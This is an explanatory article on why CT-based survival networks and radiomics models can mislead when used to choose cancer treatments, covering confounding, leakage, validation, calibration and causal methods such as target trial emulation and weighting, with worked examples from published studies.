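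iGray uses the *biologically effective dose*, which takes into account that a few large doses do more damage than many small ones with the same total. A common formula for tumours multiplies the total dose by $1 + d/10$, where $d$ is the dose per session in grays (Gy). A total of 50 Gy in five sessions therefore counts as 100 Gy, while 50 Gy in 25 sessions counts as 60 Gy.

Lou and colleagues trained the system on 849 patients, most of whom received 50 Gy in five sessions. On 95 other patients, it predicted treatment failure with an AUC of 0.77. This supports the risk score, but the prescribed dose also depends on how quickly risk falls as the dose rises. In an invented example, a patient given an effective dose of 100 Gy has a 12% risk of failure within 24 months.

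| Fall in the failure rate for each extra 10 Gy | Effective dose needed for a 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 141 Gy |
| 10% | 187 Gy |

If nearly all test patients had the same dose, models with these two slopes would rank them in almost the same order and have almost the same AUC. One would still prescribe 46 Gy more than the other, and extra radiation can damage the lungs and other healthy tissue.

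The advice is valid only if patients with the same risk score and cancer type who received different doses did not differ in other ways that affect failure. Doctors often lower the dose for tumours close to the heart or the main airways, so patients with unusual doses probably had unusual tumours. The regression must also have the right shape at doses that few patients received. The AUC does not test either assumption. According to Gianoli and colleagues, a prospective trial called RAD-AI is giving patients the calculated doses and recording how many tumours grow back, which is a much more direct test.

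### One model with treatment as an input

DeepSurv's recommender rule needs only one network. In *Personalized Treatment Recommendation System in Head and Neck Cancer*, Fei, Liu and Balakrishnan (2026) applied it to 3,266 patients from Toronto to choose among radiotherapy alone, radiotherapy with chemotherapy, and radiotherapy with a drug that blocks a growth signal called EGFR. The patients come from a public imaging collection, but the model uses only age, sex, smoking, cancer stage and treatment.

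The network's C-index on held-out patients was 0.695, compared with 0.684 for an ordinary Cox model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fei and colleagues say that the predictions should not be read as causal effects without further adjustment. They offer the predictions as "decision-support signals", but a doctor who chooses the treatment with the lowest predicted risk is assuming that the differences in risk are causal.

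Their data show why the warning is needed. Patients who had chemotherapy with radiotherapy appeared to live longest even though most had stage IV cancer, but they also tended to be younger than the other patients. The treatment groups also differed in where in the head or neck the cancer started, which the final model leaves out. The model also omits human papillomavirus (HPV) infection, because the result was missing for almost half the patients. HPV-related throat cancers usually respond much better to treatment, so a treatment given to more of these patients would look better than it is.

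The advice is valid only if age, sex, smoking and stage account for every difference in outlook between the treatment groups. The study did not test this, and the differences in cancer site alone make it doubtful.

Predictions for the EGFR drug have an additional problem because only 72 patients received it, most of whom had stage IV cancer. The network was trained on 80% of patients, so it learned from about 58 of the 72. When it predicts how someone with early cancer would fare on the drug, it has to extrapolate from very few similar patients, or none.

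The same kind of model can include information from scans. *Selection Between Liver Resection Versus Transarterial Chemoembolization in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* combined treatment with age, sex, cancer stage, two imaging features identified by radiologists and three calculated by computer. The C-index for progression-free survival was 0.707 with the three calculated features and 0.696 without them. This small gain shows that the calculated features helped to rank patients, but it does not show that they made the comparison between surgery and chemoembolisation fairer.

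## Held-out and external tests of prediction accuracy

The C-indexes and AUCs reported for hospital models come from tests that vary widely in how strict they are. The table lists four common tests, starting with the least strict.

| Test patients | Problems the test can expose | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the same hospital's patients | The model memorised its training patients or fitted chance patterns | The model depends on that hospital's scanner, patients or habits |
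| The same hospital's later patients | Scanners, staging or care have changed since training | The model depends on something the hospital has kept the same |
| Another hospital's patients | The model depends on the first hospital's scanner or mix of patients | Both hospitals' records have the same gaps or biases |
| New patients, enrolled after researchers have fixed the model and the analysis | The old records left out certain patients, or included information that doctors would not have had in time | Doctors still choose treatments for the same reasons |

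*Integrating computed tomography image features improves clinical prediction models* randomly split 1,360 patients with cancer of the upper throat into 951 for training and 409 for testing. All the patients came from one Chinese hospital with one scanner, so any quirk of that scanner affects the scans in both groups.

*Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* (Kazmierski, Welch and colleagues, 2023) reports a contest at a Toronto cancer centre in which teams trained models on data from 1,802 patients. The organisers tested the 12 entries on 750 patients diagnosed later, whose outcomes the teams never saw. They then tested the best entries on Dutch, American and Polish patients.

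Many models are never externally validated. Putz and Fietkau (2021), in *Vulnerabilitäten bei Radiomics*, cite a review of lung cancer studies that used radiomics, which means predicting from predefined measurements of an image. Of these studies, 13% had no validation and 36% had only internal validation. Reviews from 2026 found similar gaps in related uses of CT. *Deep learning models for pancreatic cancer detection on CT* found that 7 of 15 studies had external validation and none had a prospective test. *The role of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis*, on brain injury, found only four prognostic studies with independent external validation, and several of those reported lower accuracy on the external data.

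### Leaks between training and test data

A test is only held-out if no information about the test patients reached the model during training. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan look almost the same, so splitting the data by slice instead of by patient lets the network train on near-copies of the test images. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes an experiment on brain scans in which accuracy was 94% with a split by slice and 66% with a split by patient. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* gives a lung CT example with 110 patients, in which accuracy was 81–83% with a split by patient and appeared higher with a split by slice.

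Even when data are split by patient, the same scan can end up in both the training and test sets if a public collection contains it twice. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* points out that searching for identical files misses rescaled or compressed copies, so researchers have to compare the images themselves. Networks pretrained on very large collections carry a similar risk, because those collections may include the test patients. Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, warn of this for networks that analyse tissue slides.

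Researchers can also leak information through their own choices. *Multimodal Deep Learning Integrating Tumor Radiomics and Mediastinal Adiposity Improves Survival Prediction* compared six network designs for lung cancer and picked the one with the highest C-index in the test set, 0.810. It then reported that network's accuracy on the internal test set. If all six designs were equally good, one would still come out ahead by luck. With a typical error of 0.03 in each C-index, roughly what the study's confidence intervals imply, the luckiest of six would look up to 0.04 better than it is. (The team also tested the chosen network on patients from elsewhere, which avoids this problem.)

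Choosing the cut-off between high and low risk can leak information from the test set in the same way. A researcher who tries every cut-off on the test patients and keeps the one with the widest survival gap between the two groups will find a gap even if the score doesn't predict survival.

Sahin and Karacor (2026), in *Data-Efficient and Explainable Multimodal Survival Prediction in NSCLC*, took more care than most by setting aside 75 of 377 lung cancer patients and using only the other 302 for every step of model building. On the 75, the C-index was 0.655 for sorting patients into three survival groups and 0.576 for predicting survival time among those who died. These modest figures are probably slightly optimistic because they are the best of three algorithms' results on the held-out patients.

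Scans taken after treatment began cause a different problem, because doctors don't have them when they choose the treatment. Bertolaccini and colleagues discuss a lung cancer score that combines a scan taken before treatment with one taken about 12 weeks into it. Patients who die before the second scan never get a score. Suppose 100 people start treatment, 20 die before week 12, and 50 are alive after a year. One-year survival is 50 out of 80, or 63%, among patients with both scans, but 50% for someone about to start treatment.

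Most of the accuracy may also come from the later scan. Akbal, Schepers and colleagues (2026), in *CT radiomics showed no improvement beyond volume dynamics*, predicted whether individual melanoma metastases would grow during immunotherapy. Predictions from the pre-treatment scan were close to chance. With the first follow-up scan added, the AUC for predicting growth by the second follow-up reached 0.84–0.86. Such a model might help a doctor decide whether to continue a treatment, but not whether to start it.

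### Tumour volume as a hidden signal

Patients with larger tumours tend to die sooner, and software can calculate a tumour's volume from its outline. A network is therefore useful only if it predicts better than volume, stage and other routine information.

In 2014, Hugo Aerts and colleagues published a signature for predicting survival from CT scans. They started with 440 image measurements and kept four, which described the tumour's brightness, shape and texture. They fitted the signature to data from 422 people with lung cancer. It had a C-index of 0.65–0.69 in three outside datasets, and other researchers later validated it in three more.

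Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019) re-examined the signature in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*. They randomly shuffled the voxels in each scan but kept the tumour outlines, which destroyed the texture and preserved the volume. In head and neck cancer, the signature had a C-index of 0.64 with both the real and the shuffled scans, and so did volume alone. Three of the signature's four measurements were close substitutes for volume, with correlations of 0.76–0.99. One of them, energy, adds up the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour, so it grows with the number of voxels.

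The signature had passed all those external tests because tumour volume predicts survival at every hospital. Putz and Fietkau think this conclusion needs some qualification, because the 2014 study had compared the signature with volume and found that combining them raised the C-index by 0.01–0.03, and because Welch and colleagues calculated the measurements with different software. But Putz and Fietkau agree that volume explained most of the signature's accuracy.

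Neural networks often predict survival no more accurately than simple measurements do. The winning model in the Toronto contest used hospital records and only one measurement from the scan, tumour volume.

| Information used by the model | AUC for two-year survival |
|---|---|
| Records and tumour volume | 0.823 |
| Records only (best entry) | 0.798 |
| Records and scan (best network) | 0.786 |
| Scan only (best network) | 0.766 |

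The best scan-only network predicted survival more accurately than volume alone, and its predictions correlated only weakly with volume (0.22), so it was using other information in the scans. But no network that combined scans with records did better than the best model using records alone.

Newer results are similar. In the Chinese throat cancer study, a network using clinical variables, including tumour volume, had a C-index of 0.70 for overall survival, and 0.69 when the CT scan was added. The scan improved prediction of distant metastases, but only from 0.66 to 0.68. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) tested several large pretrained CT networks on 356 lung cancer scans. The best had a C-index of 0.602, with a confidence interval from 0.502 to 0.702. The second-best scored 0.533, and the rest did worse than chance.

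### Scanners, hospitals and tumour outlines

A network can also predict survival by detecting where a scan was made. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 500 patients to a dataset. At one, a referral centre, 70% of patients die within two years, and 30% die at the other. If a network detects only which hospital's scanner was used, and gives everyone from the same hospital the same risk, it will have an AUC of 0.70 on a random split of the pooled data.

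That matches the lung radiotherapy network of Hosny and colleagues, although they tested theirs at a single outside clinic, where this shortcut cannot work. In the example, the AUC within each hospital is 0.5, so researchers can detect the problem by calculating accuracy separately for each hospital and scanner. They can also check whether the network's features predict the hospital.

Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, write that a change of scanner should not change the prediction for two patients with the same disease, but in practice it often can. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* found that image acquisition settings such as slice thickness could distort a survival signature for kidney cancer. The timing of contrast dye also matters because the dye changes how bright a tumour looks.

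A model's accuracy can drop at another hospital for reasons other than the scanner. Akbal and colleagues trained their melanoma models on scans from one machine with a standard protocol, then tested them at a hospital with several scanners and varied contrast timing. The AUC of the texture model fell from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of a volume-only model fell almost as much, from 0.84 to 0.68, although volume should depend much less on the scanner. The second hospital also used different drugs, and because only 12 of its metastases grew, chance could explain much of the drop.

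Many networks need a doctor to outline the tumour, and doctors draw slightly different outlines. Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative CT deep learning of tumor and visceral adipose tissue*, asked a second radiologist to outline 30 bowel tumours. The two sets of outlines overlapped almost perfectly, scoring 0.984 on a scale where 1 means identical, but 7 of the 30 patients moved to a different risk group. A difference too small to affect the C-index can still change the risk group of a patient near a cut-off.

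### Accuracy and calibration at other hospitals

The bowel cancer study is one of the larger recent external validations. To predict relapse after surgery, it used one network for the tumour and another for the fat around the abdominal organs. The team trained both networks on 705 patients and tested them unchanged on 664 patients at two other hospitals.

| Model | C-index, training hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
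|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour network | 0.775 | 0.681 | 0.717 |
| Fat network | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.708 |
| Clinical and pathology data | 0.707 | 0.709 | 0.715 |
| All combined | 0.843 | 0.772 | 0.810 |

The networks' accuracy fell by 0.06–0.11 at the outside hospitals, while the clinical model's did not fall. Part of the drop is overfitting, because the first column measures accuracy on the training patients. The combined model was still more accurate than the clinical model at both hospitals, by 0.062 and 0.095, although the first difference could be due to chance. The clinical data did not include tumour volume, so volume may account for some of the gain.

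Wei, Zhong and colleagues got a less prominent but more worrying result when they repeatedly retrained the networks on different parts of the training data. The average C-index on the remaining patients was 0.556 for the tumour network and 0.498 for the fat network. The external results are evidence for the two networks the team kept, but they do not show that another hospital could follow the same method and get a network that works.

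In the Toronto contest, prediction accuracy fell in two of the three outside datasets. In the American dataset, only the winning model predicted more accurately than tumour volume alone, and the margin was small. The Polish patients were much less likely to have HPV-related cancer than the Toronto patients, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy there.

Calibration can fail on new patients even if a model still ranks them well. The bowel cancer model predicted too few early relapses at both outside hospitals. *Validation of the prognostic model "oncologiq palliative"* reports calibration for a head and neck cancer model that uses clinical data instead of scans. Its predictions were nearly right for later patients from the original hospital. At another hospital, predicted survival was too high at six months and too low at one year, with errors of −0.2 and 0.31 on the log-odds scale.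 For a patient with a predicted 50% chance of survival, these errors correspond to true chances of about 45% and 58%. A hospital can correct such errors by re-estimating the baseline risk, but it needs outcomes from its own patients.

### Decision curves

Many papers use a *decision curve* to argue that a model would help doctors. The calculation starts from a threshold, the risk at which a doctor would treat. Treating at a 10% risk implies accepting nine unnecessary treatments for every patient who needed one. The *net benefit* subtracts unnecessary treatments at that exchange rate:

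$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients and $p$ is the threshold. $TP$ is the number of patients above the threshold who have the event, such as a relapse, and $FP$ is the number above it who do not.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients relapse, and the model predicts a risk above 10% for 500 patients, including 180 of those who relapse. Its net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.180 − 0.320/9 = 0.144. Treating everyone gives 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111, and treating nobody gives 0. The model's advantage of 0.033 over treating everyone is equivalent to finding 33 more relapsing patients per 1,000 without any extra unnecessary treatment. Repeating the calculation at other thresholds produces the decision curve.

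The network that predicts distant metastases in throat cancer did better than treating everyone or nobody at thresholds of about 10–25%. The combined bowel cancer model had a positive net benefit at thresholds from 5% to 30%, but its advantage over the clinical model varied with the threshold and the length of follow-up.

Net benefit, unlike the C-index, accounts for miscalibration, but the usual calculation assumes that the recorded events show who needed treatment. About 70% of the bowel cancer patients had received drug treatment after surgery. Suppose 30 of 100 similar patients would relapse without the drugs and 15 with them. If all 100 had the drugs, the records would show 15 relapses, and the calculation would count the 15 patients whose relapses the drugs prevented as not needing treatment.

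The curve is even less informative about a choice between surgery and radiotherapy, because it uses one predicted risk per patient and no estimate of how that patient would have fared with the other treatment. A model could have the highest net benefit at every threshold and still favour the worse treatment. Wei, Zhong and colleagues also checked that their score predicted relapse both in patients who had drug treatment after surgery and in those who did not, but they acknowledge that this does not show who benefits from the drugs.

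### Why a biased model can pass every test

None of these tests requires doctors to change how they choose treatments. If surgeons at a second hospital also prefer fit patients, the fit-and-frail model's predictions of 72% survival after surgery and 53% after radiotherapy will be accurate there too. They would fail only at a hospital where doctors chose treatments differently. If doctors there ignored fitness, survival would be 60% after surgery and 65% after radiotherapy, and researchers might well attribute the mismatch to a different mix of patients and recalibrate the model.

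A prospective test has the same weakness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that their model based on tumour growth would pass a prospective validation under the old treatment policy and meet a leading cancer organisation's checklist for such models. It would pass a second prospective study even after doctors had begun to withhold radiotherapy because of the model.

The same dependence on treatment policy can make a sound prognostic model perform poorly in validation. If a hospital starts giving an effective new drug, a model trained on patients treated before the change will predict too many deaths there, even if it extracts the right information from the scan. Researchers can estimate how accurate the model would be if everyone had received the same treatment, but this requires causal assumptions that ordinary validation does not.

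### Uses that a good result supports

A model that ranks patients well and is well calibrated on recent local patients can help doctors tell people what to expect under the usual care and plan their follow-up. In the bowel cancer study, high-risk patients at one outside hospital relapsed at about 13 times the rate of low-risk patients, and no low-risk patient relapsed at the other. A hospital could reasonably scan high-risk patients more often. Scanning low-risk patients less often would need more caution, because doctors would find any relapses later and the study did not test the effect of that delay.

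Researchers can also use such a model to select patients for trials. A trial that needs 200 relapses to detect a drug's effect must enrol about 1,000 patients if 20% of them relapse, but only about 500 if it enrols patients with a 40% risk. The trial measures the drug's effect, so the model does not need to estimate it.

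## Observational comparisons designed to estimate treatment effects

Researchers can use hospital records to compare two treatments fairly if they plan the analysis around how patients came to get each one. The resulting estimate is valid under the same three conditions that DeepSurv's recommender rule requires.

These comparisons require that no confounder be left unmeasured (exchangeability). Analyzing the records cannot confirm this, because a missing factor isn't in them. Researchers have to ask doctors what they consider when choosing a treatment, then check whether the hospital writes it down.

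Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity). Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, note that this is the only condition researchers can test with the data, for instance by counting how many frail patients had surgery. The test gets harder as researchers describe each patient in more detail. Ten yes-or-no items define 1,024 kinds of patient, and no two scans are the same.

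The treatments must also be well defined (consistency). Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023) warn in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* that hospital records often group several versions of a treatment under one label. An estimate from such records reflects that hospital's mix of versions and may not hold elsewhere.

### Target trial emulation

Many errors come from a study's design rather than its statistics. In *target trial emulation*, researchers write down the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then imitate each part of it using existing records. *Stereotactic ablative radiotherapy versus conventional fractionated radiotherapy* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to Taiwan's cancer registry records of people with early lung cancer who did not have surgery.

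| | The trial they would have run | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with early lung cancer who can look after themselves, with no earlier cancer | The same, according to the registry |
| Treatments | Stereotactic radiotherapy in at most 10 sessions, or conventional radiotherapy in many small doses | The same |
| Choice of treatment | At random | By doctors, with adjustment for recorded differences |
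| Start of follow-up | Day of randomisation | First radiotherapy session |
| Main outcome | Death from any cause | The same |

One observational study compared 290 patients who had stereotactic radiotherapy with 61 who had conventional radiotherapy. After adjustment, the hazard ratio for death was 0.75 in favour of stereotactic radiotherapy (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.07).

Fixing the start of follow-up matters most, because it prevents immortal time bias. Suppose 100 patients are due to have surgery after a three-month wait, while 100 similar patients start radiotherapy at once. The treatments work equally well. In each group, 10 patients die in the first three months and 60 are alive after a year. If researchers count from diagnosis and sort patients by the treatment they had, the surgical group contains only the 90 who lived long enough for the operation, so its one-year survival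 is 60 out of 90, or 67%. If they also put the 10 who died waiting into the radiotherapy group, its survival is 60 out of 110, or 55%, so the sorting alone creates a 12-point gap.

A trial avoids this by assigning each patient to a group on day one and keeping them in that group. An emulation can do the same if the records show what doctors decided and when. In *Individual treatment effect estimation in the presence of unobserved confounding using proxies*, Van Amsterdam, Verhoeff and colleagues (2022) started follow-up at the last meeting of the hospital's cancer specialists before treatment, and grouped patients by the plan made there. Chen and colleagues had to start at the first radiotherapy session instead, so their data leave out anyone who died or became too ill for treatment between the decision and that session.

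The bias can return when researchers select patients by what happened later. In an extra analysis, Chen and colleagues kept only patients who received the full intended dose, which removed 13% of the conventional group and 7% of the stereotactic group. The hazard ratio moved from 0.75 to 0.88. A conventional course takes weeks longer than a stereotactic one, so patients who die early are more likely to miss part of it. If many of the removed patients had died early, excluding them would make conventional radiotherapy look better than it was. With so few patients, the shift could also be due to chance.

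Eligibility rules guard against a different error. Doutreligne and colleagues studied patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and compared salt solutions alone with salt solutions plus albumin, an expensive protein. Hospitals are more likely to enter a billing code for sepsis when they have given albumin, so patients given only salt solutions tend to have the code only if they were very ill. A study that selects patients by this code would therefore make albumin look better than it is. An observational study that imitates a trial should instead select patients by their condition on admission, as the trial would.

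Writing down the trial also shows which variables not to adjust for, since a trial would never adjust for anything that happened after randomisation. Chen and colleagues adjusted for whether patients received cancer drugs, as 28% of the conventional group and 7% of the stereotactic group did. If some patients started the drugs after radiotherapy, this adjustment could have introduced bias.

### Weighting the patients

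A well-designed emulation must still account for doctors' reasons for choosing each treatment. One common method weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of receiving the treatment they received. In the example of the hospital with fit and frail patients, these weights are easy to calculate once the hospital records fitness.

| | Patients | Chance of this treatment | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted survivors |
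|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, surgery | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 400 |
| Frail, surgery | 100 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Fit, radiotherapy | 100 | 20% | 5 | 500 | 425 |
| Frail, radiotherapy | 400 | 80% | 1.25 | 500 | 225 |

Each of the 100 frail surgical patients now counts as five, so both treatment groups have the same mix of patients as the whole hospital. Five-year survival is 600 out of 1,000 with surgery and 650 out of 1,000 with radiotherapy. These match the true rates of 60% and 65%, so the comparison now correctly shows higher survival with radiotherapy.

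Researchers can reach the same figures by modelling the outcome. They estimate survival after surgery separately for fit patients (80%) and frail ones (40%), then average over all the hospital's patients, half of whom are fit, to get 60%.

Real studies have many confounders, so researchers have to estimate these probabilities with models that may be wrong. A *doubly robust* method combines a model of treatment with a model of the outcome and gives the right estimate if either model is right. It starts from the outcome model's prediction and adds the weighted average of that model's errors. Suppose the outcome model omits fitness and predicts 72% survival after surgery for everyone. With the correct weights, survival among surgical patients is 60%, so the average error is −12 points and the corrected estimate is 60%. If instead the outcome model is right but the weights are based on a wrong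 50% chance of surgery for everyone, the outcome model's errors average zero in either group, and the estimate is again 60%. If both models omit fitness, the estimate stays at 72%.

Weights can also become very large. A frail patient with a 1% chance of surgery who had it anyway would count as 100 people, and that patient's survival could change the result. *Overlap weighting* avoids this by weighting each patient by the probability of the treatment they did not get. The weights never exceed 1, and patients whose treatment was almost certain have little influence. The result then applies to patients for whom doctors might reasonably have chosen either option, often the group that most needs advice, rather than to all patients.

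### Surgery and radiotherapy in a Korean hospital

Lee, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy and Surgery for Stage I Lung Cancer*, studied the choice facing the 70-year-old woman with a small lung tumour. They used overlap weighting to compare 216 patients who had stereotactic radiotherapy with 1,258 who had surgery at the same hospital between 2012 and 2021.

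| | Radiotherapy | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 79 | 65 |
| Current or past smokers | 61% | 37% |
| Median width of the solid part of the tumour | 18.5 mm | 13.6 mm |
| Died during follow-up | 12.0% | 3.7% |
| Five-year survival after weighting | 80.5% | 82.9% |

Before weighting, radiotherapy patients died at about four times the rate of surgical patients (hazard ratio 3.97). Weighting reduced the hazard ratio to 1.07, so nearly all of surgery's apparent advantage came from patient differences that the hospital had recorded.

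With only 73 deaths, the data from Lee and colleagues are too sparse to establish their conclusion that the two treatments have comparable outcomes. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.57 to 2.02. If five-year survival with surgery is 82.9%, these limits correspond to about 90% and 68% with radiotherapy. The results are therefore compatible with radiotherapy raising five-year survival by 7 percentage points or lowering it by 14, and either difference would matter to a patient.

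The adjustment also left out some of the doctors' main reasons for deciding whether a patient could have surgery. The team writes that its specialists judged this partly by lung function and other illnesses, such as heart disease. The model used to calculate the weights included neither. It included age, sex, smoking, a two-level grade of general fitness and several features of the tumour. After weighting, the groups matched almost perfectly on all of these, but overlap weights from this kind of regression produce such a match automatically, so it isn't evidence that the groups matched on lung function.

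If the radiotherapy patients still had worse lungs and hearts, the comparison makes radiotherapy look worse than it is. But about half of them (112 of 216) never had a biopsy, often because one would have been too risky. Some of these patients may not have had cancer, which would make radiotherapy look better than it is. Nobody can tell from the published figures which error is larger.

The two other conditions were also in doubt. Twenty radiotherapy patients were in the worse of the two fitness grades, but no surgical patients were, so the weighting removed those twenty and the result does not apply to people like them. Both treatments also varied. Surgeons removed a whole lobe in 72% of surgical patients and a smaller piece in nearly all the rest, while radiotherapy doses ranged from 28.5 to 80 Gy, given in 1 to 10 sessions.

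"AI" in the study's title refers to software that found and measured each tumour on the CT scan. Radiologists corrected the results, and the study used the measurements, along with age and smoking, to calculate the weights. The study provides evidence about the two treatments and about using CT measurements for adjustment, but it does not test a survival model, because the software did not predict survival.

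### What a scan can add to the adjustment

Lee and colleagues measured named features, which capture only a small part of what a scan contains. A chest CT also shows signs of how fit a patient is that the written record may lack, such as muscle loss, emphysema, lung scarring and calcium in the heart's arteries.

A survival network may not capture all of this information, because the features that best predict survival are not necessarily the ones that make treatment groups comparable. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*, point out that a compressed description of patients can lose information about confounders that the original data contained. They propose a method for estimating how large the resulting bias could be.

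An invented example shows how a network could omit a confounder without becoming noticeably less accurate. Suppose that 60% of radiotherapy patients and 10% of surgical patients have severe emphysema, and that emphysema lowers five-year survival by 10 points. Ignoring it would make surgery look 5 points better than it is (0.5 × 10), enough to hide radiotherapy's entire benefit in the fit-and-frail hospital. Yet emphysema would account for only about 1% of the variation in who survives, so a network limited to a few features and trained on a few hundred patients could easily leave it out.

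One remedy is to train a network to predict the treatment from the scan as well, because a confounder that has little effect on survival may strongly influence the doctors' choice of treatment. But the network may also infer the treatment from how the scan was taken. Radiotherapy departments take planning scans on a flat table, while ordinary CT scanners usually have a curved one. If the dataset contains planning scans, a network could identify the radiotherapy patients from the table alone. It would then give almost every patient a probability near 0 or 1, and the treatment groups would not look comparable. The shape of the table has no effect on survival, so adjusting for it does not reduce confounding. Doutreligne and colleagues advise leaving out anything that affects only the treatment, but an unnamed feature in a network is harder to leave out than a column in a spreadsheet.

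Written medical records may also contain confounders that are missing from their standard columns. *Uncovering interpretable potential confounders in electronic medical records* searches for these using data that include 492 surgery patients and 257 radiotherapy patients with stage I lung cancer. It aims to find confounders that people can read and judge, so a doctor could reject one that made no sense.

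### Reconstructing fitness from imperfect signs

A scan that only partly reflects fitness can still be useful if researchers know how often it is wrong. In the earlier muscle example, the scan correctly classified 80% of fit patients and 80% of frail patients, and surgery was still 13 points ahead after adjustment for muscle.

Researchers can do better if they know the 80% figure. Of the 500 surgical patients, 340 have normal muscle. If $F$ of the 500 are fit, then

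$$0.8F + 0.2(500 - F) = 340$$

and $F$ is 400, the true number. The same calculation for the 360 survivors, of whom 264 have normal muscle, gives 320 fit survivors and 40 frail ones. Survival after surgery is therefore 80% for fit patients and 40% for frail ones, although nobody recorded fitness. Repeating the steps for radiotherapy gives 85% and 45%, and the averages are again 60% and 65%.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how often muscle correctly indicates fitness. If researchers put that figure at 90%, the same equations would give 67% for surgery and 58% for radiotherapy. The correction also assumes that muscle is related to treatment and survival only through fitness. That assumption would fail if surgeons considered muscle itself when choosing a treatment, or if muscle loss shortened life in some other way.

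Researchers can estimate how reliable each of several signs is from how often the signs agree. Two signs with unrelated errors agree in 68% of patients if each is right 80% of the time, and in 82% if each is right 90% of the time.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues built their 2022 method, PROTECT, on this idea. They studied 504 people from nine Dutch hospitals with stage III lung cancer, which has spread within the chest. Of these, 224 were to have chemotherapy and radiotherapy at the same time, and 280 one after the other. Having both at once is harder on the body, so doctors prefer it for fitter patients. But doctors judge fitness partly by seeing the patient, and they don't record that impression.

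PROTECT treats fitness as a hidden quantity that influences the recorded performance score (a grade of how active the patient is), kidney function, the choice of treatment and survival. A second hidden quantity, tumour behaviour, influences variables such as weight loss. The researchers wrote an equation for each recorded variable and fitted all the equations together. They also built in some medical knowledge, for example that fitter patients should have better performance scores.

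| Analysis | Hazard ratio for giving both at once | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.66 | 0.53–0.82 |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 0.81 | 0.60–1.09 |
| PROTECT | 1.01 | 0.68–1.53 |

The apparent benefit shrinks at each step, as one would expect if doctors gave the harder treatment to fitter patients. The last step is less certain than the first. Pooled trials gave a hazard ratio of 0.84, which is closer to the estimate from ordinary adjustment than to the one from PROTECT. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that their patients, who were older and frailer than those in the trials, may not have benefited. That is plausible, but both intervals include 0.84, so PROTECT may instead have overcorrected.

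PROTECT also estimates an effect for each patient, and these estimates favoured giving both treatments at once for 274 of the 504 patients. Its C-index was 0.59, well below those of many CT models proposed for guiding treatment. PROTECT was not designed to rank patients by survival, so the low C-index is only weak evidence against it. But its individual recommendations have little direct support, because even the average effect has a wide interval.

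The method used no scans. Muscle area on CT could serve as another sign of fitness, provided it met the conditions above.

### Answering only where past patients give support

A model can produce a prediction for any patient under any treatment, including combinations that never occurred in its data. *CaMeWM*, a model for two versions of chemoembolisation for liver cancer, adds a check before it predicts. One version delivers the drug on tiny beads, and 29 of the 79 patients in the data received it.

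A network first uses the scan before treatment and eight clinical variables to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each version for a similar patient. The model excludes any version with a probability below 5%. For each remaining version, it generates eight possible follow-up scans and estimates survival over the next three years from each. It then averages the eight estimates, subtracts more when they disagree more, and recommends the version with the better result.

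The check is a sensible way to respect positivity, but this cohort hardly tested it. With only two versions, at least one always has a probability of 50% or more, so the rule can exclude one option but always leaves the model another to recommend, and the reported abstention rate was zero. The 5% limit also depends on estimated probabilities, and a 3D network trained on fewer than 65 patients at a time cannot reliably distinguish a 3% probability from a 10% one.

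Using a doubly robust method, the researchers estimated that following the recommendations would raise average survival, counted up to three years, from 103.6 weeks to 113.2, a gain of 9.6 weeks (95% interval 0.6 to 18.1). This estimate relies on patients' actual survival, not the generated scans, so unrealistic scans could not inflate it directly. But most of the information about how the advice would work comes from only about 40 of the 79 patients, those whose treatment matched the recommendation. The estimate also assumes that the scan and the eight variables capture every reason for the doctors' choices. Nobody has tested the model at another hospital.

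Researchers call systems that simulate a patient's future in this way medical world models. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) identifies 14 studies that meet its strict definition and describes most of the evidence in the field as retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. It warns that better image generation makes it easier to produce futures that look plausible but are medically wrong. A realistic follow-up scan is therefore not evidence that the model estimated the treatment effect correctly.

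### Accuracy as if everyone had one treatment

Weighting can also correct held-out tests that a biased model would otherwise pass. In the invented hospital, the model that omits fitness passes because it predicts 72% survival after surgery, and 72% of new surgical patients survive. If the test records include fitness, researchers can weight those patients to represent everyone in the hospital. The weighted survival rate is 60%, so the model's prediction is 12 points too high. A model that correctly predicted 60% would pass the weighted test but fail the ordinary one.

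The records used to test the model must include patients' fitness, but the model need not take fitness as an input. Boyer and colleagues separate the variables needed for the test from the model's inputs. Researchers could therefore test a network that uses only the scan, as long as the hospital also recorded the reasons for treatment.

A simulation shows that the ordinary test can pick the wrong model. The simulated patients' treatment depended on a known variable, and the simulation measured how well two models would predict outcomes if nobody had treatment. One model ignored treatment, while the other used weights to represent untreated patients.

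| Model | Mean squared error, ordinary test | Weighted test | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Weighted to represent no treatment | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

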